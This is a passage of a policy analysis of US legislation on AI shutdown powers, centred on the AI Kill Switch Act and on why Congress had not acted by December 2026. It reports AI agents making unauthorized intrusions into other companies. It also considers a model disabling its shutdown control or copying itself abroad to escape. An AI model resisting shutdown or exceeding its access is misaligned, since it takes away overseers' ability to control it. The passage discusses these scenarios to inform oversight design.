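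| Sanders's proposal | At all times | Congress, through the ban itself | When the government enforces the ban |

### Order first or judge first

Mowshowitz wants officials to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterward, because losing control of AI could be permanent. Cimino compares Anthropic's approach to the way the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replies that those are ordinary dangers, and that even for those the government can get a temporary order from a judge without telling the employer beforehand. Under the workplace safety law, such an order lasts at most five days. Federal mine inspectors who find an imminent danger can order miners out immediately, without going to a judge.

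The Constitution allows both approaches. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal officials halt surface mining immediately and hear the operator's objections later. The justices relied on the law's prompt review and its specific criteria. The Kill Switch Act also requires an answer within five days, but it treats silence as a refusal. Its phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended" by the developer is also much vaguer than the mining law's criteria.

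A rough calculation supports acting first when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose shutting down a model for five days would cost its developer and customers $500 million, while leaving a dangerous one running would cause $100 billion in harm. The shutdown is then justified if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.5 percent. A judge who required the government to show that disaster was more likely than not would refuse to order a shutdown at a 10 percent chance, even though the expected harm would be $10 billion. But the same arithmetic would justify a shutdown on very weak evidence, and an official who disliked a company could always claim that the possible disaster was large enough.

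Congress could combine the two approaches by letting an order take effect at once but expire after a few days unless a judge extended it. An order under the Kill Switch Act has no expiry date, and the company would have to persuade the appeals court to suspend it. If orders expired automatically, the government would have to justify keeping the model offline.

### Fixed numbers or expert judgment

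Fixed numerical thresholds let companies know whether a law applies to them and limit what a hostile official can do, but they become outdated as computing gets cheaper. A threshold based on the number of operations then applies more widely, as Sacks warned, while one in dollars, like the $100 million in the Kill Switch Act, applies less widely. If the price of computing halves, a developer can use twice as much before the Act applies. DeepSeek's cheap training run suggests that a strong model might already fall below the Act's threshold.

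The thresholds for harm are a bigger problem. Bot Mutiny, citing Politico, notes that none of the AI incidents reported in the summer appears to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Commerce could have argued that hundreds of agents capable of breaking into companies were about to cause harm on that scale, but a judge with no duty to defer to Commerce would have wanted strong evidence. Cimino said the draft took its threshold from California law. That law uses the threshold mainly to decide what developers must assess and report, and a high threshold does less harm there than in a power to stop a disaster.

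The alternative is to let experts decide. The Kill Switch Act would let DHS revise its definitions every year, after considering what new models can do and the burden on small businesses. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that developers might therefore choose the least demanding one. Expert judgment can keep up with the technology better than a statute can, but the government may not have the experts it needs, and relying on their judgment gives the president's appointees more room to favor some companies.

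### Before release or after an incident

If officials wait for an incident before blocking or shutting down a model, they can act on what it has done instead of predicting what it will do. Waiting also avoids holding back useful models on the basis of tests that can't yet measure loss of control. But the first incident could be a catastrophe, and by then the developer may have published the model's weights. Blocking a model before release takes effect while the weights are still on the developer's servers, but it does nothing about an escape during internal testing.

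A near miss inside the company falls between the two. It is a real event that investigators can check, and it can happen while the model is still easy to stop. The Kill Switch Act comes close to this approach, since most of the incidents it covers require no harm. But its exclusion for testing undermines the approach, because developers are most likely to see a near miss first in tests.

### Attacks on the switch

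A switch that can turn off a widely used model would be a target for hackers, foreign governments and perhaps the model itself. The Kill Switch Act reduces this risk by leaving the controls with the developer. DHS would send the company an order but could not shut the model down itself, so an attacker would have to break into the developer's systems or fool its staff with a forged order. Developers can already cut off their own customers, as Anthropic did in June, so much of the danger exists without the Act.

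A harder problem is that the model itself might prevent a shutdown. A model that got as far into its developer's systems as OpenAI's agents did on July 19 might be able to disable a shutdown control on the same network. The Act would count this as an incident, but a shutdown order would fail if the control no longer worked. Developers would need a way to cut off the servers that doesn't depend on systems the model can reach. The Act requires a "technical capability" but doesn't require the developer to prove that it works when a model is trying to prevent shutdown. DHS could require regular drills in its rules.

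### Copies, foreign models and open weights

An American shutdown order cannot recall copied weights, so if a model has copied itself to servers abroad, or its developer has published the weights, other copies could keep running. The Act also does little about foreign developers. DHS could investigate abroad where the law allowed, and a foreign company that earned enough from a hosted service would meet the Act's definition, but forcing it to comply could be hard. A developer that only published its weights for others to run would usually have no duties under the Act.

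Lieu answers that the most urgent danger comes from models that companies keep on their own servers. He told CNBC in August that these models were already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies", according to his office's summary of the interview, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The 2026 incidents support him so far, because they involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose developers could have stopped them if they had noticed in time. That is a good reason to pass a limited law, but the argument will weaken as models that anyone can download become more capable.

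### Hospitals and utilities that depend on a model

A sudden shutdown could hurt a hospital that uses a model to read scans or a utility that uses one to balance its grid. The June export order caused a smaller disruption of this kind when an American legal technology company lost the model on which it had built its platform. The Kill Switch Act requires DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. But an emergency order only has to be proportionate, and the company that receives it may not tell its customers until after it arrives.

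The bill's gentler options would help here. DHS could order a developer to cut off a model's internet access for most users while leaving a hospital's version running, or to switch the hospital to an older model. Someone would have to prepare these options in advance, and an older model may not do the same job. A regulator could require hospitals and utilities to keep a backup that runs without the model, which they need anyway because a model can fail on its own. But if the hospital's copy is the one misbehaving, keeping it running could be more dangerous than turning it off.

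### A president with a grudge

Every official involved in a shutdown order under the Kill Switch Act can be fired by the president at will. These officials could describe minor misbehavior by a disfavored company's model as an unintended goal, shut the model down, and leave a rival's running. Even if they never used this power, it could pressure a company to change its politics or its contract terms.

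Lieu argues that the government has already shown it will use such power without a law. He wrote that in June it had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies", with no defined risk thresholds and no option between inaction and a complete shutdown. His bill would at least require a stated legal ground, a proportionate order and a report to Congress, and would give the company a route to court, all of which would improve on the letter that Anthropic received.

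Under the Kill Switch Act, a president who found the new procedure inconvenient could still have the Commerce Department send another export letter. To prevent that, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only one. Anthropic's draft would reportedly forbid any other federal "department, agency, or officer" to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, although Cimino says that it would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. A ban on other procedures would protect companies best from arbitrary orders, but it would be dangerous if the remaining procedure were too slow or too hard to use.

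## Why Congress had not acted by December 2026

Congress has been debating how to regulate AI since at least May 2023, when leading developers began asking for regulation. At a Senate hearing that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". Richard Durbin, who then chaired the Judiciary Committee, said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them", according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence* (2023).

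### From closed forums to a public alarm

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wanted Congress to be ready to regulate AI before it caused serious problems. In June 2023 he announced forums at which industry leaders would educate members, Good Morning America (2023) reported. The Senate held nine that autumn behind closed doors, including one on "doomsday scenarios". In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that called for $32 billion a year for research but left any legislation to the Senate's committees. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call the secrecy a "consequential mistake". Public hearings might have built more pressure for a bill, but it would still have had to pass a Republican-controlled House.

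In 2025 the main fight was over whether states could regulate AI. That May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans made another attempt in November. They hoped to attach the language to the annual defense bill, but failed. President Trump then issued his December 2025 order against state AI laws.

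Most of the bills that address loss of control date from the summer of 2026. Members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called for a committee vote in September on the FRONTIER Act. He also wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The new language would have filled one of the bill's clearest gaps, but the bill stayed in committee.

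The alarm of September began on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), an AFP story, describes what followed. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown four days later. On September 14 Schumer, by then the minority leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Trump posted his "hoax" reply on September 14 as well.

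The House soon left for a six-week recess. On November 3 Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January 2027. On December 1 Senate Democrats chose Schumer to be majority leader again, over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. Van Hollen got 12 votes (Lee, *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*, 2026) in a secret ballot (MPR News, *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). AI had been an issue in that contest too.

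### A president who never had to veto anything

Congress has not sent Trump a bill restricting frontier developers. His opposition gave Republican leaders little reason to use scarce floor time and divide their party over a bill he would probably veto.

Trump has opposed federal restrictions on AI developers, and he has been most dismissive when the reason for them is loss of control. He has supported other legislation that covers AI. In May 2025 he signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. In a December 2025 order he asked for a federal law on AI to replace state laws. The Accord he signed in September 2026 also leaves open the possibility that its safety measures will eventually become law.

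### Leaders who control the floor

Speaker Mike Johnson decides which bills the House votes on. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that he signaled in September that the House would do nothing on AI before the recess. Members can force a vote without the speaker's consent if 218 of them sign a discharge petition. But a bill must normally spend 30 legislative days in committee first, and the House met so rarely after July 23 that the two newest bills almost certainly hadn't reached 30 days by early December.

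The Senate's leaders were more open to a law, but most bills need 60 votes there to end debate, and Republicans held only 53 seats. Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. Sources told Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill, and that the bill was the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the elections (LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). They thought the senators might introduce it the following week.

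On September 15 Roll Call asked senators where things stood. Their answers suggest that the Senate was stuck for several reasons:

- Thune thought his bill was the "right approach" but wasn't sure, "with everything going on right now", that it would get any traction.
- John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, said he didn't see a solution "to the point that it's going to have a vote". He mentioned the short time available and other priorities.
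- Cruz said his Commerce Committee was working hard toward a possible vote, but "the question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?"
- Maria Cantwell, who was outside the talks, wanted strong federal standards with independent testing, and told colleagues to stop saying that "the industry can do what it wants".
- Josh Hawley wanted to formalize the administration's informal testing.
- Thom Tillis wanted the industry to go first, with "a kind of Manhattan Project" on regulating itself.

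Only Barrasso's answer was mainly about the schedule. Cruz and Cantwell described a disagreement over how strict a law should be, which more time alone would not have resolved. Several senators said that Republicans barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that day, a week after Coxon resigned. If most of them had considered the danger urgent, they would probably have discussed it more.

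### The dispute over state laws

Preemption was a harder obstacle than most because it divided people who wanted regulation. Many Republicans and companies were willing to consider federal duties mainly because a federal law could replace state laws. Many Democrats and safety groups thought modest federal duties did not justify giving up the state laws. Roll Call reported in June that a safety group thought Obernolte and Trahan's draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". By September, some safety advocates and some Democrats disliked the bill because of its preemption clause, while Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was citing Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing.

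The stakes grew as states passed more laws. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, according to LaCasse. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked new state duties on outside audits, so it could have stopped part of California's program before it started.

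The revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI outline avoid much of the conflict by letting states go further than federal law. That should unite more Democrats, but it removes what Republicans and developers most wanted from a deal, a federal law that overrides state laws. The president has asked Congress for such a law, and companies gain much less from a federal law if they must still obey California's rules.

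Preemption can't explain every delay, though, because the bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal leaves state law alone and had still gone more than a year without a floor vote. In September the two senators wrote to congressional leaders asking for one. They argued that recent attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about the danger and that industry-led evaluations "are not enough".

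### Too many committees

AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so responsibility for it is "scattered across committees that rarely move together", as eNCA put it. The FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act, the CAISI bill and the Senate's bill on remote access to chips each went to a different committee. Hawley is running his inquiry into the Hugging Face breach through a subcommittee on disaster management. A comprehensive law would need several committee chairs to cooperate, and any of them could delay it.

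Several Democrats want a single committee to take charge of AI. On September 29, Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan Senate select committee (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator Gallego's office published a similar request for a panel to study workers, children, elections and energy as well as national security. Ted Lieu privately proposed a House version to Democratic leaders, according to Solender. On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Schumer and Van Hollen that the Senate "is acting too slowly" and proposed a select committee to work alongside the existing ones (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

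A select committee ordinarily studies a subject and can't send bills to the floor unless its chamber lets it. Without that power, it might only add more hearings. Congress has used select committees to speed up legislation before. In 2002 House leaders set up one that combined recommendations from about a dozen regular committees into the bill creating the Department of Homeland Security. The bill became law about five months later, though in that case President Bush wanted the new department.

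Van Hollen and Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan each proposed a joint committee. Slotkin modeled hers on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, founded in 1946, which could write legislation as well as oversee the government's nuclear work. A committee like this would deal with the problem directly, but existing chairs would have to give up some authority.

There is little evidence that rivalry between committees has blocked a bill. No chair is publicly known to have stopped an AI safety bill to protect a committee's territory, and the House Science Committee approved its CAISI bill without difficulty. The division of responsibility among committees better explains why Congress was slow to agree on one plan than why leaders didn't bring any plan to a vote.

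### Money on both sides

Leading the Future, the largest political group funded by the AI industry, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It is a super PAC, so it can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It wants one national set of AI rules and opposes candidates who favor strict state regulation. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. Public First Action also had other donors.

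Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving Congress, thinks technology executives' political money decides what Congress does about AI. He wrote that these executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass those laws. "I don’t think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he added, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

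The election results count against the strongest version of that claim. AI groups had put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 races by the end of September (Terpstra 2026, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) reports that they changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the super PACs backed lost anyway, as did their biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina.

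But the money could still have had an effect before the election losses in November. A member who expects a large advertising campaign against supporters of regulation may quietly decide not to push a bill, and nobody could measure that. The industry also didn't all want the same thing. On September 9 OpenAI emailed congressional offices asking them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", while its president was among the main funders of a group that had attacked advocates of state regulation. Massie's complaint may therefore apply better to what a law would contain than to whether Congress passes one.

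Democratic campaigns also had money for the opposite message. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 federal and governors' races with ads on technology accountability, at an estimated cost of $60 million. Between 2020 and 2024 it had found just two ads that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight campaigns for stricter regulation and wants Democrats to keep using the message, so it has a reason to emphasize the number. Most of the ads connected technology companies with the cost of living or political corruption. Some warned about AI's dangers, but candidates who won by attacking data centers had not necessarily promised voters a law on AI systems that escape human control.

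### Why loss of control is a harder subject

The Take It Down Act shows that Congress can overcome the general obstacles to AI legislation. Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored it, the Senate passed it unanimously, and the House passed it in April 2025 by 409 votes to 2. Victims of the conduct it banned could testify, hardly anyone defended that conduct, and the president's wife campaigned for the bill. Congress also did not have to decide which state laws on AI development would survive.

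A law on loss of control has few of these advantages. Members disagree about whether the danger is real, and a member who accepts Trump's view has no reason to support even a cheap reporting rule. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim, but it recovered quickly and nobody was hurt. Supporters are asking colleagues to act on a prediction, because the worst outcomes they fear haven't happened. Many Republicans do take the danger seriously, including Hawley, Luna and Nathaniel Moran, the Texan who cosponsored the Kill Switch Act, but they did not control what came to the floor.

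Supporters of a new law also disagree about how far it should go. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause, while some Democrats want safety reviews or mandatory incident reports. This disagreement gives cautious members an easy reason to wait. It shouldn't prevent a modest law, since someone who wants a pause could still vote for incident reports. But a few members might refuse to support a weak law if they thought it would reduce the pressure on Congress to do more.

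Fear of losing to China affected this subject more than others because the strongest remedies would slow AI development. Johnson and Trump had both warned of losing to China, and Trump added that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. Members have been much more willing to regulate AI when a bill is aimed at China. The House, for example, voted overwhelmingly for the Remote Access Security Act. An incident-reporting law would hardly slow American developers, so this fear explains opposition to a pause better than it explains the lack of any law.

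The election-year calendar is the weakest explanation. When Congress returned on September 14, the House had four working days left before members went home to campaign, too few to write a careful bill on a complicated subject. But House leaders set that schedule, and the special session Luna proposed would have changed it. The elections also can't explain why the Hawley-Blumenthal bill made no progress between September 2025 and the summer of 2026, or why Congress had passed nothing since members returned in November.

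### The weeks before January

In the lame-duck session, between the elections and the start of the new Congress, members announced plans for the next Congress but passed no law on frontier AI. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published their outline, and Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, announced a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a group that can promote bills but has no formal power over them. All pending bills will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

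The annual defense bill was the best remaining opportunity for Congress to act. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members often attach other measures to it. By mid-October, the House had passed its version for 2027, but the Senate version had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Congress had not sent the president a final version by early December.

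Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported one attempt to use the defense bill to pass AI legislation. Such an exemption could make it easier for developers to agree to slow down or share safety information. David Sacks opposed this as a step toward a cartel. The exemption would not require developers to report an escape or stop a model.

### What the elections changed

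The largest change is that Democratic leaders will decide what reaches the floor from January. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, which left her out of its negotiations. Schumer said in September that if Trump didn't act, "Congress must". His rival Van Hollen had proposed mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described Senate Democrats as debating how to establish guardrails quickly.

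But Democrats can't pass a law alone unless Trump agrees to sign it. The day after the elections, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. If they do, and every member votes, they will need this much help:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed, if all Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | None |
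| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 29 |

Democrats look able to find the four Republican senators they need to reach 60 votes, since Hawley already has his own bill and Cruz and Thune have been negotiating one. Overriding a veto would be much harder, because eleven Republican senators and a sixth of the House's Republicans would have to defy their own president. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote requirement with a simple majority, but that wouldn't help them override a veto. Hashim nonetheless considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before, and a president facing a popular bill from a hostile Congress might prefer to negotiate.

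Loss of control will also have to compete with other AI issues for the new majority's time. More than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to exit polls that Hickok and Rotenberg cite. That category covers worries about electricity bills as well as escaped models. On the same day, voters passed more than 30 local and state measures to restrict data centers. Hashim thinks AI didn't decide how people voted, except in some local races and ballot measures. Hickenlooper's letter mentions entry-level jobs, energy bills and water for farms before catastrophic risk, though he also asks his colleagues to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

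Attaching a measure to the annual defense bill may be the most practical way around a veto. In December 2020 Trump vetoed that year's bill, partly because it would rename military bases that honored Confederate officers. Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021, and the bill became law, including a section that set up a national AI research program. Few members had cared much about the AI provisions either way. A duty to report escaped models would attract more opposition, and Trump could threaten to hold up the defense bill until Congress removed that duty.
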